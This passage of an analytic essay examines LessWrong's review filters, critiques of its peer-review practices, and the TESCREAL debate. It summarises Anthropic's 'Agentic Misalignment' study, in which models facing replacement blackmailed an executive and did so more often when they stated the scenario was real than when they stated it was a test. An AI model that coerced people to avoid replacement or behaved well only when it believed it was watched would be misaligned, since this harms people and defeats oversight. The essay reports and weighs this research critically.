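By RationalWiki's count, Yudkowsky's institute published no article in a peer-reviewed journal in its first eleven years, until 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell judged that donating to the institute would work against its own goals, partly because its claims about AI did not engage with mainstream research. His assessment became the most popular post LessWrong had ever had. Karnofsky later softened his verdict, ran the foundation that became Coefficient Giving, and then joined Anthropic.

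In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field grew outside the usual academic channels. They examined four settings where its members meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that this culture fuses moral convictions with factual claims, so outsiders need to understand the culture to judge the claims. Their study explains how an idea could spread without hostile experts examining it, but does not establish whether any particular idea is false.

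The philosopher David Thorstad objects on grounds of quality. In *Epistemics Part 1*, Thorstad wrote that effective altruists often publish through blogs, forums, podcasts and foundations' reports, which are accessible but lack the anonymous vetting by independent experts that scholarly work gets. *Epistemics Part 1* is itself a blog post, and Thorstad conceded that the blog was largely unvetted too.

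### How LessWrong filters posts

LessWrong users judge posts by voting them up or down, and votes count more when they come from users with more karma, the points earned from earlier votes. The Alignment Forum is more selective. To become members, writers must gain "significant trust" from existing ones, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The forum's moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough.

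The third filter is a yearly review, in which users look back at older posts. According to LessWrong's guide, a post needs two preliminary votes to enter a month of discussion and at least one written review to reach the final ballot. Voters then spend a budget of points. In *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a vote of strength 1 takes 1 point, strength 4 takes 10 and strength 9 takes 45. This scale is quadratic, although one reader objected that it isn't. Each extra unit of strength takes one point more than the last, so strength 4 takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points, and strength *n* takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

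With 90 points, a voter could give two posts a 9, nine posts a 4, or ninety posts a 1. Suppose one reader gives essay A a 9 and three readers each give essay B a 4. B wins by 12 to 9, although its supporters spent only 30 points in total and A's spent 45. The system rewards broad support over one person's strong preference. It also favours people who read a great deal. A commenter under *Are we full of bullshit?* worried that only very active users would spend all their points and so have more power than the average voter.

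| Filter | Who judges, and when | Who is anonymous | Can it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karma | Any user, after publication | Voters | No, but unpopular posts sink from view |
| Alignment Forum | Members and moderators, mostly on a writer's past posts | Nobody, as a rule | Only on that forum |
| Yearly review | Users who vote or write reviews, a year or so later | Voters | No |
| Journal peer review | Usually two or more specialists, before publication | Reviewers, and often authors | Yes, and editors can demand changes |

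In its first yearly review, LessWrong's team hid the authors' names and shuffled the posts. It later stopped doing this, partly because readers know who wrote a post as soon as they open it. Friends and rivals can therefore vote based on the name. In the most recent completed round, covering posts from 2024, 94 people wrote reviews, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. Of the posts that got at least one review, 196 ended with a positive total, and the forum displayed 50 as the year's best. The process has a real advantage over journals, which seldom reassess a paper a year later. But a single review is little scrutiny, and the reviewer need not know the subject.

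Open comments have a similar weakness, because how closely they examine a study depends on who chooses to comment. When a user shared the study by Ahmed and colleagues on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't find its main point, the user who had shared the study apologised for the confusion, and another comment suggested tidying the formatting of abstracts. Nobody discussed whether the study was right about the forum.

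### Why researchers stayed away

Defenders of this system point first to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works poorly. The work is hard and unpaid, and so many reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, a leading conference, condemned the practice in its ethics rules. The team that built the Alignment Forum thought it might have started a journal twenty years earlier, but that a forum allowed faster and more thorough review.

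Another defence, from the forum user aog in *aog's Shortform*, is that isolation frees people to develop ideas that seem strange elsewhere, because members of a small "scene" feel less pressure to defer to outsiders who don't share their assumptions. Alignment is a fair example. Most academics thought it "very fringe" until quite recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, and journal referees might well have rejected its early papers. But inventing ideas is separate from checking them. And in 2003 Nick Bostrom did manage to publish a philosophy paper containing the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

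In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed three common reasons that safety researchers outside academia had given in private for not publishing in the usual venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these is a criticism of peer review, and the first is close to admitting that they work in a closed circle.

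There is also evidence in favour of peer review. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna followed papers submitted to four leading economics journals and found that those the referees liked better were later cited more. Citations measure what other economists find useful, which is not quite the same as truth, but the finding suggests that referees can recognise good work.

### Conferences, companies and a new journal

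The choice between LessWrong and the journals is less stark than it used to be. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Researchers of all kinds post papers online before review, so safety researchers are no longer unusual for doing it. Some also publish first on LessWrong.

Much of the rest comes from AI companies, which screen their papers differently. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked drafts for anything unflattering and commented mostly on appearances. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. A company paper can therefore be technically excellent and still be a poor guide to what the company found.

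Theoretical alignment research has the fewest places to publish. MacKinlay and Riedel started their journal because work on the foundations of alignment often needs more scrutiny than a blog post gets, but rarely suits machine learning conferences that reward high scores on standard tests. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name, and to include with each accepted paper a reviewer's summary of its contribution and caveats. They hope to publish papers about a month after submission. The journal's advisers include Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson.

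The editors first hoped to take submissions as early as April 2026. According to *The Alignment Journal*, a later announcement, they began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal is a concession to the critics, and it will probably face Duncan's problem as well. One team member said that taking money from AI companies carried too great a risk of bias, but that the journal would consider personal donations from the companies' current or former employees.

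### Which claims have held up

Duncan Sabien defended Yudkowsky's institute on the EA Forum, writing that its core predictions about "emergent drives and deception and hacking and brittle proxies" are coming true. A brittle proxy is a measure, such as a test score, that stops tracking what a system's makers want once the system optimizes hard for it.

In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, urged caution about evidence that AI systems scheme. They compared this research with the ape-language studies of fifty years earlier, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. They also noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon.

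Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where they had access to email. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials, and some models acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical before going ahead. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

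The repeated trials make this much better evidence than a single odd transcript. They support an early claim by the forum's writers that a capable system can know what people would object to and do it anyway. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the results do not show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Claude also blackmailed in 55% of trials when it stated that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested, so good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside one.

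Other early ideas have held up less well. Krueger has complained that the forum's writers long took for granted that AIs would be "rational agents" and that an AI might base its decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. A model that calls blackmail unethical and then commits it doesn't look much like an agent with one consistent set of preferences. The second idea, which Roko's basilisk depends on, is still speculation.

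The forum's claims about the risk of human extinction are its most important and the hardest to test. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one puts that chance at 10% and the other at 0.1%. Humanity surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against the first forecaster. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so by Bayes' theorem your confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

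## The TESCREAL critique and the answers to it

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that a family of seven ideologies, including LessWrong's rationalism, motivates the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who took part in the movement for about a decade before turning against it. Their paper "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, traces the race for AGI through these ideologies to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

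### Seven ideologies, one acronym

| Ideology | Central idea | Tie to LessWrong's circle |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to gain abilities far beyond human ones | Yudkowsky calls himself a transhumanist |
| Extropianism | An early libertarian form of transhumanism, in favour of limitless growth | Yudkowsky was an active Extropian in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute |
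| Cosmism | Minds descended from ours should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel, who wrote its manifesto, worked at that institute |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | It grew up around LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good | Many people belong to both movements |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Nick Beckstead, one of its founders, used LessWrong |

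Several of these ties appear in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a defence of the term that Torres posted on LessWrong. Torres explains there that early drafts of the paper had so many long "-isms" that they were nearly unreadable.

Torres had already argued for the grouping in a Twitter thread in March 2023, which began with the claim that all seven ideologies came out of eugenics. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the paper bases its case on four features the ideologies share: common roots in eugenics and overlapping communities today; an expectation of either utopia or apocalypse; widespread discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ; and rich and powerful supporters, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman.

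Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, Francis Galton and his successors wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. In the 1990s, genetic engineering made it possible in theory to improve people within one generation, and Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of this second wave. They see AGI as its latest project, a superior being that would bring about the transhumanists' utopia. They accept that many people who work on AGI hold none of these views.

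The paper's description of rationalism relies heavily on LessWrong's account of itself. According to Globaia's digest, the paper quotes the forum's welcome page, which gives its purpose as "improving human reasoning and decision-making" and says that its team mainly wants "powerful AI outcomes to be good". Both quotations are fair. The paper accuses the community of being obsessed with intelligence, and its leading figures of approvingly citing Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ.

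The critique combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the seven ideologies have common origins, that they share members and money, that their followers believe much the same things, and that they are doing harm now.

### Does descent from eugenics matter?

Rationalism grew partly out of transhumanism, which did have a eugenicist among its early advocates. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The Extropians turned transhumanism into an organised movement around 1990, and Yudkowsky came out of that movement.

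The case is weaker for effective altruism. *Against TESCREALISM*, a reply on Substack, traces that movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead. Torres points out that Ord had already co-written a defence of transhumanism with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That links one founder to transhumanism, but the movement began with global poverty, and the case for malaria nets doesn't depend on transhumanism.

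Tracing a present view's origins, even perfectly, would not show that the view is wrong. Galton also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and doctors rightly use them. Bad origins are a reason to check whether the old errors survive. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the same kind of argument against the critics, tracing their rhetoric to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid twentieth century, but this doesn't refute them either.

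Torres has a better argument, that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, "eugenics on steroids", and not merely descended from it. The old eugenicists wanted to perfect the human species, while transhumanists want to go beyond it. Whether this is damning depends on what "eugenics" means. If the word covers any use of technology to improve human traits, it also covers parents who screen embryos for a fatal disease, and it no longer implies that anyone has done wrong. If it means coercion and racial ranking, as when governments sterilised people against their will and eugenicists ranked races by worth, Gebru and Torres have to show that these exist in the movement today.

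### Race and the far right

The critics do have evidence about race, though much of it concerns other parts of the TESCREAL bundle. In 1996 leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on their mailing list. Bostrom wrote on the same list that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". When Torres found the email, Bostrom apologised for a slur in it but, Torres says, did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he added that IQ scores had been rising. Years later the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that deducted points from people with an IQ below 120.

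Curtis Yarvin, the founder of neoreaction, commented on Overcoming Bias, and some of his sympathisers gathered on LessWrong in its early years, where they found people willing to discuss eugenics. Yudkowsky firmly rejected neoreaction, and hardly anyone in the 2016 survey identified with it. This is good evidence against calling the forum neoreactionary but much weaker evidence against calling it racist, because people can believe that some races are innately less intelligent and still call themselves liberals or libertarians.

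Gideon Lewis-Kraus made a more measured criticism in the New Yorker in 2020. He thought outsiders were right to object to some rationalists' conversations about race and biological sex differences, but said these were a minority of their discussions. He was writing mainly about the readers of Scott Alexander's blog. Duncan goes further and accuses the community of having "incubated" race science and an affection for autocracy.

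In June 2024 the Guardian connected this history to Lightcone. It reported that administrators of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were trying to recover about $5 million that they said had helped to buy the hotel that became Lighthaven. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who was convicted of fraud after the exchange collapsed in 2022. The Guardian also reported that a conference at Lighthaven had attracted a self-described "liberal eugenicist" and speakers with racist and misogynistic connections.

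The two halves of that story have little to do with each other. The dispute over the money was about whether FTX's creditors should get it back, which has no bearing on anyone's views on race. The guest list is more relevant. Lightcone rents Lighthaven out, so a speaker's presence there doesn't mean that Lightcone's staff agree with the speaker. But the staff choose whom to rent to and can fairly be asked about it, whereas the forum's users have no say.

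### How much the groups overlap

In the 2016 survey, 21.7% of LessWrong respondents called themselves effective altruists. Among effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, and by 2020 the figure was 8.2%. These are large shares for one web forum, but most LessWrong respondents did not identify with effective altruism, and the movement later found most of its recruits elsewhere.

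The overlap is greater among leaders and donors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky each fit most of the seven labels. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded rationalist organisations, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Gebru and Torres therefore have good support for their claims about a small set of influential people, but the label is much harder to justify when readers apply it to everyone who uses the forum.

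Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the claimed link with Cosmism. He said "I've never in my life met a cosmist" and added sarcastically that he was apparently great friends with them. Torres can point to Goertzel's job at Yudkowsky's institute, but that is a weak connection between Cosmism and the people who use the forum now.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

Torres has defined the word in at least three ways. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), a TESCREAList is at first someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later in the same article anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. In the LessWrong post, Torres requires a belief that humanity ought to create a posthuman species, while allowing that Gebru may see it differently. The definitions cover different people:

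| Test | Yudkowsky | The investor Marc Andreessen | An effective altruist on LessWrong who cares only about malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses most or all of the seven | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Has links to more than one | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Wants a posthuman species | Yes | Unclear | No |

The newest definition is the best of the three because it is based on a belief and leaves out people whose only link to the group is whom they know. It also makes the acronym less necessary. One LessWrong reader asked why Torres didn't just say "posthumanist", and Torres replied that academics already use that word for something else. Another reader suggested "transhumanism", which doesn't have that problem, and complained that Torres had carefully documented the posthuman ambitions but gave no sources in the post for calling these people racist and sexist.

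Torres also wrote, without citing a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A reader, also without a survey, guessed that the share was below 20% even among tech company employees.

### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

The label is hardest to justify when it groups together the two men in the table. Yudkowsky wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen wants to speed up development and thinks that delay will lead to the deaths of people whom AI could have saved.

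Brennan, a critic of grouping these movements together, also gives the most helpful defence of doing so. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024) concedes that the movements' quarrel depends on shared assumptions: human minds are not unique, the future will soon become very strange, AI will do much to determine it, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the movements to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Outsiders who come across the debate do need someone to explain this background.

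Brennan objects that Torres assumes everyone in a conversation believes its premises. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres replies that the paper never called the seven groups identical, and attributes their quarrels to "the narcissism of small differences". Torres compares the ideologies to places on a wall map that are separate up close but look like a single spot from across the room.

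In defending the grouping on LessWrong, Torres uses Gil Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos", as the example of an accelerationist instead of Andreessen. Verdon wants superintelligence as soon as possible and doesn't mind if it replaces humanity, provided that it is conscious and spreads through space. Yudkowsky also wants superintelligence, but only once researchers know how to give it humane values. He has said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about one another and have fun. The only significant difference Torres finds between the two men is whether the AI must share human values. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) also reports Torres's view that the split between doomers and accelerationists is a family quarrel.

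Yudkowsky's remark is startling, and it supports what Torres says about Yudkowsky's ultimate hopes. But the one remaining difference determines whether Yudkowsky expects people alive today to survive and what he wants governments to do now. A legislator who knew only that two witnesses were TESCREALists couldn't guess whether either would support a ban. Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, as Brennan points out, and is therefore closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is. The comparison is also easier to make with Verdon than with Andreessen. Torres quotes Andreessen hoping for higher productivity, augmented intelligence, cures for disease and interstellar travel, all of which a person can want without wanting a new species.

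### Trading present people for future ones

Torres thinks the shared vision is dangerous because an enormous future good could justify almost anything. Bostrom supplied the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> digital lives. Then lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>, saves 10<sup>52</sup> × 0.01 × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives on average. The roughly eight billion people alive today are a tiny number in comparison.

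Brennan answers that philosophers mostly treat such results as paradoxes to escape, and that people who worry about AI don't think the danger is tiny. The second point is right, and it matters more than Brennan suggests. If the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%, roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate, the expected death toll among people already living is 800 million. That is reason enough to act, even without counting future people. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about the facts about AI, which seems correct for most people who worry about AI.

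Yudkowsky is again the awkward case. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". As Torres says, that reason is about the far future, although a few survivors would be better than certain extinction on anyone's ethics. Brennan defends him by noting that every nuclear power takes some risk of nuclear war for other ends, and that a moratorium like the one Torres wants would need enforcement too. That is a fair defence of his treaty proposal, but not of his remark about survivors.

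### Is it a conspiracy theory?

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called the TESCREAL idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Torres calls the charge "risible" and says Sennesh and Hughes relied on a handful of social media posts, before Gebru and Torres had published anything on the subject. The charge doesn't fit Gebru and Torres's paper, because a conspiracy theory needs secret coordination and the paper relies largely on published manifestos, open affiliations and known donations.

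The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a better objection, calling the TESCREAL concept "highly polemical" and saying it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered in May 2026 that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and has challenged Lazar to tell the story of the race to superintelligence without all seven ideologies.

Lazar doesn't need to meet that challenge. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, researchers met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to work on simulating every feature of intelligence, and the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. All of this came before the Extropians. A complete history of the present race would probably mention each of the seven ideologies, but it would also mention graphics chips and Google's advertising profits. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google want to make money. The seven ideologies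 explain why particular people founded and funded DeepMind and OpenAI much better than they explain why large companies now spend so much on AI.

### Present harms and the charge of hype

Gebru and Torres's most useful argument about harm, which doesn't depend on eugenics, is that nobody can design tests for every use of a system meant to do anything, because there is no complete list of its uses. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays by checking its answers on X-rays whose diagnosis they know. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". In the Anthropic experiment, Claude blackmailed far more often when it stated that the scenario was real, which is evidence for their worry. Many alignment researchers would agree that nobody can yet show such systems to be safe, which is why some of them want development to stop.

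The other harms in the TESCREAL critique include the environmental damage from training large models, companies' mistreatment of workers, and the habit of describing AI as human-like, which lets companies avoid responsibility for what they build. These are complaints about AI companies, and a company that cared only about profit could cause all of these harms. To blame LessWrong, a critic has to show that its writers helped to start the AI race. There is some evidence for that, since Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

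Gebru and Torres also say that companies use the language of safety as cover. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that fear of an apocalypse drives members of the movement to build AGI first, and that the humanity they hope to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. The argument about fear fits companies that warn of extinction while building more powerful models, but it fits Yudkowsky badly because he wants everyone to stop. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres accuses him and his co-author Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind concern about safety. But Yudkowsky has been open about his transhumanism for decades, and a reader who rejects it can still ask whether his warning is correct.

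Some critics dismiss both the warnings and the promises as hype. In September 2026, Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* described the claim that the industry is on the verge of AGI as "typical Silicon Valley speculative hype". That is now hard to defend as a judgement about what AI can do. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The point Gebru and Torres made in 2024, that earlier attempts to build AGI had largely failed, is now much weaker.

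The charge still applies to some of the promises. Wars and famines persist for reasons other than a shortage of intelligence, as Jaiswal notes, so a machine that proves theorems may do little to end them. Yudkowsky's early forecasts were also badly wrong. In 1996 he predicted that the singularity would come in 2021, and he later expected his institute to build a superintelligence by about 2010. Faster progress also makes the testing problem more serious, because people are giving these general systems more kinds of work, including work that nobody planned for when testing them.
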